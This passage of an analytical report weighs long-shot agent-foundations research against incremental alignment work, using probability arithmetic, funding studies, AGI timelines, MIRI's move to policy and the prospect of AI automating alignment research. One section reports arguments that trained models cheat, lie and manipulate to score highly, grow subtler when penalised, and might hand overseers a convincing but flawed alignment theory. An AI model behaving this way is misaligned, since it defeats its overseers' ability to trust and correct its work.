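| Tries to solve part of the central difficulty | About 3 | Work by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, with MIRI's support |
| Might help if it succeeds far beyond his expectations | 1 or 2 | Natural abstractions, very ambitious interpretability |
| Could add a little safety if other work solves the difficulty | About 2 | Current interpretability, getting AI systems to ask about ambiguous cases |
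| Assumes the difficulty away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more | Truthful AI, splitting AI into narrow services, agreements between developers |

He thought even the MIRI-supported work addressed pieces of the problem that were too small, and progressed too slowly, to improve humanity's odds by much. He also thought most of the field's working hours went to research that didn't address the problem.

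The count is one person's rough impression. Soares wrote imaginary dialogues with the people he was criticising and didn't check most of them with those people first. MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thought would help, so the list of passes partly reflects MIRI's taste. One commenter complained that he had left out their own design for an agent, which provably won't try to kill everyone if its designers set one parameter high enough. (The commenter admitted that nobody could run it in its current form.)

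The reasoning behind the test is a simple product:

$$P(\text{solves the difficulty}) = P(\text{meets its goals}) \times P(\text{meeting them solves the difficulty})$$

A project with a 90% chance of meeting its goals scores zero if those goals are irrelevant, however varied its results. A long shot with a 1% chance of meeting its goals scores 0.5% if there is a 50% chance that meeting them would be enough.

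But if there is even a 1% chance that the safer project's goals are the ones that matter, it scores 0.9% and wins. The test therefore settles the choice only for someone who is very sure that the difficulty is real and that they have described it correctly. Soares accepted that he could be wrong about this, but he thought it much more likely that one of a hundred people with the right goals might achieve them than that the problem didn't exist.

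A co-author of the truthful AI proposal replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. They said they couldn't see that part clearly, and feared that working on it directly too early would produce work that missed the point. They preferred to study several related subjects and revisit the hard part from time to time. This is a reasonable objection, since researchers who can't yet state a problem can't easily tell which goals would solve it.

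### A bet on natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is betting that very different minds will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts if they learn from the same world. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he uses the example of gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their motion grows, and soon only the gas's energy, volume and number of particles are useful for prediction. That is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so both have reason to think in those terms.

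Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to make this precise with "natural latents". Take a system with parts *X*₁ to *Xₙ* and a summary of it, Λ. The summary has to make the parts independent of one another:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

The summary also has to be redundant, meaning that an observer could work it out from many different parts of the system. Temperature roughly meets both conditions. An observer can work it out from many different regions of the gas, and once they know it, measuring one region tells them almost nothing more about a distant one. A summary that meets both conditions contains all the information that the distant parts share.

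If the research succeeded, people could reliably read an AI system's concepts. Researchers now usually decide in advance what to treat as a unit of meaning in a neural network, such as a single neuron, and often find that it represents several unrelated things. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth describes finding the network's real units instead, choosing one that represents a good goal, and writing it into the part of the system that searches for plans. He calls this last step "retargeting the search".

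Soares thought this would solve a big part of the problem but doubted that the world's abstractions are natural enough for it to work. One commenter on the 2025 update thought that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not share them. Another argued that values are spread messily through a mind, and that replacing them could be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch.

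### A bet on learning theory

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from the mathematics of learning. A standard measure there is regret, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn about its environment:

$$\text{regret} = \text{reward of the best policy for the true environment} - \text{reward of the agent}$$

A proof that regret stays small for every environment in some large class applies to any agent that meets the proof's conditions, whatever its design. The usual proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. But a real agent is much smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold a complete hypothesis of it. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

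Kosoy has used this theory to propose a way for an AI to work out whom it should serve. If this worked, nobody would have to write down human values. The AI would infer which programs the universe was running before the AI was switched on, pick out the ones that behave like agents, and deduce their goals. It could not cheat by altering people's brains later, because that wouldn't change which programs ran before the AI did.

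The plan needs exact definitions of "running a program" and "being an agent", and Kosoy thinks the theory can provide them, at least roughly. Yudkowsky was sceptical. He pointed out that there is no independent record of what people would want in situations far outside their experience, and he thought it would be much easier to build an AI that accepts correction.

### Wentworth's falling odds

Not everyone who does this work thinks it is a long shot. When Wentworth published *The Plan* in 2021, he gave his approach a better-than-even chance of working in time, although he guessed that AGI was only 10 to 15 years away. He expected the field to agree on its main questions and tools within about five years, and progress to speed up after that. In January 2023, the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy still introduced him with those odds.

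By the time of *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he had largely given up hope that the field would come together. He put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%" but gave no firm figure. He and Lorell thought they would need to become three or four times as productive to be roughly on track.

The 2025 update gives no new odds. Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold and says the main task is to find the next one, though he doesn't yet know what it will look like.

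"Below 50%" could mean 40% or 4%. Someone who gives a project a 40% chance of solving a central part of alignment doesn't need an argument about variance to justify working on it. Soares thought the same line of research was very unlikely to succeed, so he and that person could agree on pursuing it but disagree about whether it is a long shot. The higher estimate may also be inflated, because researchers choose their own projects and are therefore exposed to the optimizer's curse.

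### A hundred agendas or six

Soares wrote that he would start to think the odds might favour humanity if a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas were as promising as natural abstractions and had two hundred people working on them. He would think this even though he expected each agenda to fail.

A hundred independent agendas, each with a 1% chance of working, have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. By Soares's count, perhaps five agendas might solve part of the central difficulty. At the same odds, even six would have only a 6% chance of producing a success.

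These are the chances that a theory works, not the chances that humanity survives. In the example at the start of the report, a successful long shot raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 30%. If successes after the first add nothing, six such bets raise the overall chance to about 1.8%, eighteen times the starting figure, and a hundred raise it to 19%.

The agendas might not be independent, however. They could all rely on one premise, for example that minds follow general principles simple enough for people to discover and write down. Suppose this premise has a 10% chance of being true, and each agenda has a 10% chance of working if it is true and none otherwise. Each agenda still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success among *N* agendas is now

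$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^N)$$

| Number of agendas | Chance of a success if independent | Chance of a success with one shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 18% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

With six agendas, the shared premise lowers the chance of success by only about one percentage point. With a hundred, it removes most of the benefit, because the chance of success can never exceed the chance that the premise is true. A field that has grown to 20 agendas should therefore look for different premises. Ten more agendas with the same premise would raise the chance of success from 8.8% to 9.6%, while ten with a different, equally likely premise would raise it to 14.7%.

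This calculation assumes that one success is enough. Soares described even the best agendas as solving a chunk of the problem, and if humanity needs several chunks, correlation can help. Suppose two pieces of theory are both necessary and each has a 10% chance of working. The chance of getting both is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they always succeed or fail together. Correlated research also did better in the threshold model.

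### How different the real agendas are

Theorists seem to have been converging. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth reported that by early 2022 he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same problem, which was how to match the concepts inside a mind to things in the world. Wentworth took this as an encouraging sign that the field was maturing. He may well have been right, since reaching the same problem from different directions is some evidence that the problem is important. But it also means that they could all get stuck on it.

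Wentworth looks for problems like this, which he calls robust bottlenecks, meaning obstacles that block many different plans. He argues that understanding abstraction is one of them. If he is right, solving it would help a lot of other research.

Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda needs an AI's concepts to match human ones closely enough for people to choose a goal from among them. Kosoy's proposal identifies people by the programs they run and deduces their goals from those programs, so it might still work if human and AI concepts don't match. But both agendas work only if a compact mathematical theory of agents exists and someone can apply it to the systems companies build. The real agendas therefore probably fall between the two columns of the table, though nobody has measured where.

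The AI company Conjecture tried to make the field more varied. It argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that newcomers could get advice mainly on a few existing research directions and had little encouragement to develop new ones. In 2022 it ran an incubator called Refine, meant to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. Conjecture ended the programme after one cohort. *What I Learned Running Refine* explains that pursuing the original aim properly would have taken more effort, and that another training programme was already doing well at bringing people into the field.

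### What happens when funders back risky science

Biomedical research offers some evidence on whether giving scientists room for bold projects is worthwhile. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses people rather than projects, supports them for a long time and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, gives three-to-five-year grants for specific aims and stops funding them if they aren't renewed.

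The study followed 73 scientists who won HHMI support between 1993 and 1995, tracking their work until 2006. According to MIT News, it compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held a special NIH award for promising projects. The HHMI scientists published roughly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the prizewinners. They also had about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least successful earlier work. That is what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

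The scientists weren't assigned to funders at random, so HHMI may simply have picked people who were about to do their best work. The blog Nintil calls the effect suspiciously large and doubts that the approach would work as well outside a small elite. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, add that nobody can tell which feature of HHMI's support made the difference.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) suggests that ordinary funding discourages risk. It examines 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, measures the riskiness of each in four ways based on the papers it produced, and checks whether the NIH renewed it. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

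| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually good or bad results | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Papers that displaced earlier work | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A change from the scientist's own earlier subjects | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Subjects unlike those of others in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Some of this penalty may be sensible, since funders should stop supporting some failed projects. But among the grants that were renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents later cited more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that reviewers judge risky projects too harshly.

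More freedom doesn't always lead to more breakthroughs, though. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics from five years before tenure to five years after. Their work became more novel after tenure, and about two thirds took up at least one new topic, but they published fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of their fields. Mathematicians, whose discipline is probably the closest in the study to agent theory, also published less overall.

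Five years may be too short to judge novel papers, which Franzoni and Veugelers say take longer to attract citations. Still, the tenure result makes it harder to credit HHMI's success to security alone. Unlike tenured professors, HHMI scientists eventually had to earn renewal. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* surveyed academics about hypothetical grants and found that a grant's length and size had little effect on how much risk they said they would take.

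This evidence supports giving able people several years to pursue an unusual idea, and it is a reason to suspect that conventional grant panels would undervalue agent theory. It is of very little help in judging whether a particular 1% estimate is right. Highly cited biology papers are also much more common than theories that solve a central part of alignment. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that many risky proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough, which is a reason to apply something like Soares's test before rewarding risk.

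### Knowing when a bet has failed

Funders who back many long shots need some way to drop the failures. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches, and that much of the field would then move to whichever approach had produced good results. This works only if people can tell which approaches are succeeding. A theorist can check whether a proof is correct, but a correct proof might have nothing to do with real AI systems, and it could take years to find out.

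An early attempt by Wentworth to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of black and white cells, basically failed, but his similar attempt on a small image-generating network went quite well. In 2022 he reported that his theory was progressing faster than he had expected and its practical use slightly slower. He acknowledged that this pattern can be a warning that a theory is becoming disconnected from reality.

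In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell began building an image editor that would let users change natural features of a picture, such as the position of one person's head. They spent three to four months trying the easiest approach at every step. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure because they couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong or they had applied it too crudely. Wentworth later called the project a pretty major mistake.

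Informed readers also disagree about how well the research is going, so a funder who asked them whether to continue would not get a clear answer. One commenter on the 2025 update doubted that natural latents were much progress and thought Wentworth had jumped to a general theory from too few examples, yet ranked him third among all philosophers of alignment. Another guessed that some 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts.

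Wentworth replies that experiments on current AI systems can give plenty of feedback about the wrong thing. Engineers could measure a glider's range after every change and improve it for years without getting any closer to the Moon. He thinks researchers don't yet understand alignment well enough to know what to measure. Soares makes a related point about the left turn. He expects today's models to mostly behave well, so their good behaviour is no evidence against his view.

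That is a fair criticism of relying on easy measurements, but it doesn't make theory easier to judge. A view that predicts no early warning signs is also hard to correct if it is wrong. Wentworth's choice of test cases is a better answer. If abstractions are natural, the mathematics should work for gases, fluids and electronic circuits as well as for AI, and people can test it on those systems now. In 2024, he and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. They had nothing notable to report, but a success would have been useful to engineers and persuasive to outsiders.

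Early tests can be useful even if they aren't very reliable. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 years of one researcher's time, and each independent idea has a 1% chance of working but takes five years to finish. The money covers 20 ideas, with an 18% chance of at least one success. If a test after one year could identify four fifths of the failures, the same money would be enough to try about 55 ideas, and the chance would rise to 42%. Even if the test also wrongly rejected half of the ideas that would have worked, the chance would be 24%.

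Franzoni and Veugelers say that funding in stages suits projects that can start small and reach clear milestones quickly. Theory is cheap to start, since it needs little equipment, but its milestones are often unclear. A theorist could partly fix this by agreeing in advance on a result that would count against the idea, such as failing to recover the known laws of a simple fluid within two years. The funder would also need about 35 more ideas worth trying, but Soares counted about five in the whole field.

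## Whether theory can pay off in the time left

A theory of agents can't save anyone if researchers finish it after somebody has built a superintelligence. The value of a long shot is therefore a product of three numbers:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{works, given enough time}) \times P(\text{ready in time}) \times \text{gain if it works}$$

The hypothetical long shot from the start of the report has a 1% chance of raising humanity's prospects from 0.1% to 30%, which adds an expected 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the incremental project. If the 1% assumes unlimited time, the long shot also needs at least a one in three chance of being ready in time to match the incremental project. If the 1% already allows for the deadline, no further discount is needed. The deadline applies to incremental work too, but that work usually takes months or a few years rather than decades.

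In his 2022 review of alignment research, Soares wrote that work like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's might eventually lead to an understanding of minds good enough to align them. At the pace of the previous decade, he expected this to take a century. He added that early breakthroughs might lead to later ones and shorten the wait, or that if fifty people did such work instead of three to six, one of them might find "a thread that unravels the whole knot".

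### A century of work and a nine-year deadline

In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. For simplicity, suppose AGI has an even chance of arriving in each nine-year period if it hasn't arrived already.

If theory advances steadily and needs exactly 100 years, it has a 2^(−100/9) chance, or about 1 in 2,200, of being ready before AGI. But perhaps a single decisive idea would be enough, with about a 1% chance of coming each year. The average wait would still be a century, but the idea would have an 11% chance of coming before AGI.

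The table gives the chance that theory comes first under both assumptions. It also gives the chance for a field with ten times as many researchers, generously assuming that the work would go ten times as fast.

| Median wait for AGI | 5 researchers, steady progress | 5 researchers, sudden breakthrough | 50 researchers, steady progress | 50 researchers, sudden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | almost 0 | 3% | 3% | 22% |
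| 9 years | 0.05% | 11% | 46% | 56% |
| 20 years | 3% | 22% | 71% | 74% |
| 50 years | 25% | 42% | 87% | 88% |

With five researchers and a nine-year median, even the version with a sudden breakthrough adds only 0.03 percentage points to humanity's chance, about a third of what the incremental project adds. With fifty researchers, it adds 0.17 points and is again the better choice. But a theorist can't choose the size of the field, and fifty people can't easily divide a problem that nobody has stated precisely.

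Engineers would also need time to build the theory into a real system. If that takes two years, these chances fall by about a seventh when the median wait is nine years, and by half when it is two years.

Two people can give humanity the same 0.1% chance for opposite reasons. One thinks alignment is extremely hard but expects AGI to take fifty years, which leaves a reasonable amount of time for theory. The other thinks alignment would be manageable in fifty years but expects AGI in two, and should probably work on something other than theory. MIRI's own range of timelines is wide enough to affect this choice. According to *The Problem* (2024), its staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

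### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI made agent foundations its main work in 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, which Soares declared largely a failure at the end of 2020. It spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it decided to prioritise policy and communications over research.

When MIRI explained this change in 2024, it said it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, so they found it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few further advances. MIRI's hopes for policy had risen. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* magazine calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer had opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking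 everyone for their probability of doom.

MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity. It chose policy because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, worldwide. It expected governments to pass strong enough laws only if politicians understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children, so it chose to say this bluntly instead of bargaining for small concessions. In the meantime, it asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects quickly if they later decided to.

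Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the 2024 announcement. She thought MIRI's greater strength was research, at least beyond the short term, and that it could use its experience with agent foundations to support safety standards. She also expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific agreement about the risks than by hoping for substantial regulation.

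MIRI went ahead with the change. By December 2025 it had a communications team of about seven full-time staff and a governance team that was drafting an international agreement. It still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that included most of its governance work.

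In autumn 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, MIRI said that the global conversation on AI had begun. It pointed to calls for a possible industry slowdown from chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. Those calls fit Thiergart's hopes for company insiders at least as well as MIRI's strategy, although MIRI's public campaign may have helped prompt them.

The change is evidence that extreme pessimism can lower the value of theory as well as raise it. MIRI had spent years on agent foundations, but when its hopes fell further, it did not bet more on theory. However, MIRI also became more optimistic about policy at the same time, which confounds the evidence. An organisation that lost hope in theory but found nothing better might have continued with it.

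### A halt as a rival bet

A worldwide halt is also unlikely. Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one.

How much time a halt would gain depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone, before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, they might gain a couple of years before someone in another country caught up. With global enforcement, the halt could last for decades.

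Suppose fifty theorists would need ten years on average to make a breakthrough that could come at any moment. Six extra months would give them a 5% chance of success, two years an 18% chance, and twenty years an 86% chance. Only a global delay would help theory much, and that is also the hardest kind to achieve.

Restrictions on AI development would have to cover more than computer chips, because the computation needed to train a system of a given ability has been falling to a third of its previous level every year. After ten years at that rate, a project that once needed 59,000 chips could run on one. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on AI algorithms as well, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. Someone would then have to decide whether a new theory of agents helps people align AI or build it.

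Public opinion may have made a halt to building more capable AI more likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that Coxon's warning received more than 150 million views and that demand for meaningful regulation rose enormously afterwards. But most regulation would let companies keep building more capable systems, so a halt could still be unlikely despite much greater support for regulation.

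However, a campaign for a halt could compete with theory even if a halt remained unlikely. Suppose a halt would also raise humanity's chance to 30%. The long shot with five researchers has a 1% chance of working and an 11% chance of being ready in time, so its chance of doing both is about 0.11%. A campaign would match it by making a halt 0.11 percentage points more likely. Nobody could detect such a small change, so the campaign's supporters would never know whether they had achieved it.

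The two bets also depend on each other, because theory probably needs the extra time a halt would provide, and a halt without research eventually leaves the world where it started. Scher and colleagues list an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years as one condition that might justify ending a halt. A government that agreed to a halt would need people who could build that record, and it would help if some of them had already started.

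Soares and Yudkowsky think humans shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer), and let the smarter people work out alignment. MIRI notes that regulators would find it easier to tell whether enhancement had succeeded than to judge when it was safe to resume work on AI.

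Enhancement may also take too long. Soares doubted that there was time for "superbabies", children chosen or altered before birth to be highly intelligent, but he encouraged people to try. Even if doctors could do this today, the children would need about twenty years to grow up. If the median wait for AGI is nine years, there is a 21% chance that it takes more than twenty years. A commenter on MIRI's announcement thought uploading was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away. Another wanted people to start building the field anyway, because a pause might be short or fragile and only researchers who were already prepared could use it.

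### Leaving the work for AI to finish

All these calculations assume that people do the work. In April 2025 the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov questioned that assumption in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*.

Nesov thought AI systems might be able to do alignment research before or during the transition to much more powerful AI. Somebody would have to tell them what to work on, and an unfinished theory could serve as instructions even if human researchers would have needed decades to make it useful. Without such a theory, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which research to pursue. He thought the argument applied particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and methods for controlling AI are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

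Human work on theory is then valuable almost entirely for guiding what the AI systems work on. Suppose the remaining theory would take today's theorists a century, and AI systems have one year to complete it. The systems would have to work 100 times as fast as the theorists, or 95 times as fast if people made five more years of progress first. But those five years could make a large difference if they kept the systems from spending their one year on the wrong theory.

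One commenter agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory was probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. Time spent on it also can't go to policy or the safety of existing systems. In the running example, a factor of ten would reduce the long shot's contribution to 0.03 percentage points, less than a third of the incremental project's. The factor of ten is only a guess, but any factor above three would make the incremental project the better bet.

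The same commenter worried that current theory might be wrong and that handing it to AI systems could entrench its errors. This is a serious objection to Nesov's argument, because the theory would have the most influence when people had the least time to correct it.

Others asked who would instruct the systems. If AI companies keep most of their computing power for their own projects, a theory that the companies' managers don't respect may never get any. Theorists would then need to gain credibility with those managers, perhaps to the detriment of the theory. Another commenter disagreed because competition had so far led companies to sell access to models nearly as good as their best, which outsiders could use themselves. A third thought public access might end once the models became too useful for hacking, or once companies could earn more by keeping them to themselves. If progress was accelerating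 by then, being even 90 days behind could be a severe handicap.

Developments in mathematics favour the second commenter so far. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its model Astra had solved ten major open problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the public price of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the results was that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in algebra. Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, both publicly available, have since proved the same result in ordinary chat sessions. A theorist with a good question can therefore afford to ask a strong model, although the companies still get the strongest ones first.

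### Who checks the results

A more hostile reply was that the AI doing the research would itself be misaligned and untrustworthy. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument against plans to automate alignment research. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more likely to solve it but more dangerous to use.

Recent evidence supports this worry. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that are motivated to score highly and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to do so. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Such a model might give its supervisors a persuasive theory of alignment that doesn't work.

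Mathematics offers some protection because people can check every step of a proof with software such as Lean instead of trusting whoever wrote it. Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, relies on this in its plans to automate alignment research. It thinks theory is easier to automate safely because people have better ways to filter what the systems produce, and it values one proof as highly as a thousand experiments. It is making both theoretical and experimental bets, and accepts that all of them could fail.

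That seems right for theorems, but someone still has to determine whether a proof about idealised agents applies to a real AI system. One of Nesov's commenters concluded that, if AI help is coming soon, the most important things to work on now are a way to verify an approach and some evidence of whether it can work. Both goals are more specific than general progress on a theory.

### Proving theorems and choosing them

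By late 2026, AI systems were already doing some of the work that Nesov had in mind. A researcher at Resolution used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a major theorem in geometry that supports a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, the researcher first worked with agents on a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Other agents then carried it out in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines of Lean for around $135,000. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of the learning theory.

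AI has also contributed directly to agent foundations. Wentworth and Lorell study summaries called natural latents. One conjecture is that if a summary containing some randomness roughly meets their two conditions, then so does one without randomness, with errors at most a fixed number of times larger. In 2026 Claude Fable brought that number down to 698. Further computer-checked proofs from several contributors reduced it to 517, then 96, then less than 7.

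In both cases people had already decided what to prove, as they had with the ten problems Astra solved. Writing about those ten, thezvi says that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question and letting the model work on it. If so, knowing what to ask is increasingly the harder part.

Agent theory seems to need good questions more than faster proofs. Wentworth doesn't know what the next foothold after natural latents will look like, and Kosoy still needs an exact definition of what makes a program an agent. According to Anthropic (2026), the mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of AI on research-level problems, think that most research is working out what the question is and little of it is solving well-specified problems.

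Even in ordinary mathematics, faster proofs haven't made everything faster. AI can often do in minutes what would have taken the blogger dynomight hours. But dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates an overall gain in productivity of only about 50%, because thinking of theorems and organising and explaining them still takes time. If AI makes a share *f* of the work almost instant and leaves the rest unchanged, then

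$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

A 50% gain corresponds to *f* = 1/3 and would shorten Soares's century to 67 years. AI would have to take over 91% of the work to shorten it to nine years. It might reach that share sooner for an agenda like Kosoy's, which needs many difficult proofs, than for one whose main concepts are still missing.

This formula may be too pessimistic, because proofs that are easy to produce can also help people choose questions. A theorist who thought of twenty definitions of an agent once had time to explore only one or two. Now an AI system can look for absurd consequences of all twenty, and the theorist can discard the definitions that fail.

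People would still need to understand the results. After the ten problems in August, OpenAI used simple prompts to give its next model 4,000 open problems, and released 722 papers in October. *Slopocalypse* (2026), a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, says the papers were so disorganised that experts struggled to find what mattered, and that some proofs were wrong. It also argues that mathematicians value solved problems mainly as a sign of new understanding. Alignment researchers have an even stronger reason to insist on understanding, because somebody will eventually have to decide whether to stake everyone's life on the theory.

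AI may well learn to choose good questions too, but that alone would not make long-shot theory research pay off. Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already automated mathematics. A system that can find the missing ideas in agent theory can probably also find better ways to build AI, and companies will have strong reasons to use it for that. As one of Nesov's commenters pointed out, finishing alignment research sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives even sooner.

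The best time to use AI on agent theory may therefore be before AI can do all of the research itself. This favours theorists who can turn a vague problem, such as how to build an agent that accepts shutdown, into precise conjectures that today's models can work on. Theorists whose ideas need another ten years before anyone could state a conjecture are relying on a halt in AI development, or on AI systems that nobody yet knows how to trust.

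## What doom-centred framing does to motivation

A theorist whose idea needs ten more years of work has to keep working on it while expecting to fail. Yudkowsky proposed dignity as a goal partly to help people in this position. A researcher who cares only about whether humanity survives gets little encouragement from doubling a chance that still rounds to zero, so Yudkowsky suggested that people become emotionally invested in something they could obtain.

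### Three ways to keep working

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* starts by observing that people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, even if some action would still give them the best chance available. An alignment researcher might lie in bed depressed, or take a well-paid technology job and spend the money on short-term pleasures.

Giving up can also be a response to incentives. In Growiec and Prettner's economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but they can't hedge against human extinction. A greater risk of extinction therefore makes them more impatient and reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it. For example, if humanity had a 10% chance of dying out each year, there would be only a 35% chance that anyone would be left to benefit from a project that pays off in ten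 years. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has shown that alignment researchers behave this way.

The 60-second summary gives three remedies. People could change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them as much as they should. This would be ideal, but people have rarely managed it. They could change their beliefs by convincing themselves that something they can do makes survival likely, which the summary calls hope. Or they could change their goal from survival to improving the log odds of survival, which is Yudkowsky's remedy.

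He preferred the third because changing a goal, unlike adopting a false belief, lets a person keep an accurate picture of the world. According to the summary, a new goal can also lead to worse choices, but this is the smaller danger. A commenter on the summary compared researchers to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight until their last breath without coming to believe in a miracle.

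Yudkowsky also wrote that someone who helps humanity die with one more dignity point would die with a hundred points of their own. This gives people something to be proud of even if everybody dies.

However, the score can discourage long shots if people award themselves points only for results. The long shot from the start of the report fails 99 times out of 100 and earns no points when it does, so a researcher who wants to feel they achieved something will prefer the incremental project.

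To avoid this, researchers would have to take credit for making a good bet, whether or not it worked. Yudkowsky did so when he wrote about MIRI's failure. He was glad MIRI had tried, because alignment might have needed only one serious attempt, and without MIRI nobody would have made one.

He has nevertheless reduced his own efforts. He wrote in the 2022 post that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and had partly burned himself out. He didn't regret it, but he was now taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard". He thought he had already earned a lot of dignity and could be a little kind to himself.

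This makes sense if he measures effort by how much it raises the chance of survival, since one bit of log odds raises that chance far more at 50% than near zero. Measured in dignity, though, every bit is worth the same. So even the inventor of the measure seems to have found dignity less motivating than a real chance of winning.

### The objection that it means giving up

In the best-known reply to the post, LessWrong user AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to "help humanity die with dignity" was emotionally the same as giving up. They didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for the future they wanted. They also worried that the post would push readers into ineffective gloom, when its purpose was to keep them working.

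Part of this objection is that a person who wants to have put up a decent fight can feel satisfied long before one who wants to win. Under Yudkowsky's definition of dignity, there is no reason to be satisfied early, since any further improvement in the odds would earn more dignity, but people may respond more to the word's ordinary meaning.

Ladish found the "dying with dignity" framing depressing because it "centers dying". An internet search for the phrase mostly turned up terminally ill patients who chose to end their lives, and in that sense it means accepting death. Ladish preferred "playing to your outs", which describes someone who is still trying to win, but wanted to keep Yudkowsky's insistence on facing the odds.

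They also disagreed about hope. Yudkowsky told readers not to focus their emotions on a goal they probably wouldn't reach. Ladish focuses on a glorious future anyway, because it helps with getting up in the morning, and thinks a person can do this while knowing the odds are terrible. If so, people can separate two things that the second remedy in the summary combines, enjoying the thought of success and believing that it is likely.

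A climate activist who joined the discussion had come to a similar view from experience. Despair had left some people in the activist's movement suicidal and unable to act, and was becoming a main threat to its work. The movement responded with training and task forces, which the activist said were working. Members found that people did not need to be optimistic to have the kind of hope that makes them act.

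### Readers who despaired and readers who started work

Some readers were badly upset. One said that the idea of doom had harmed them and that the post had brought them to tears. This reader guessed, without data, that such thoughts hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers pretty badly. Another saw no way the post would make them happier or more productive. The distress lasted beyond the first few days. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources updated a year later, says that many people had by then posted their own emotional strategies for facing doom.

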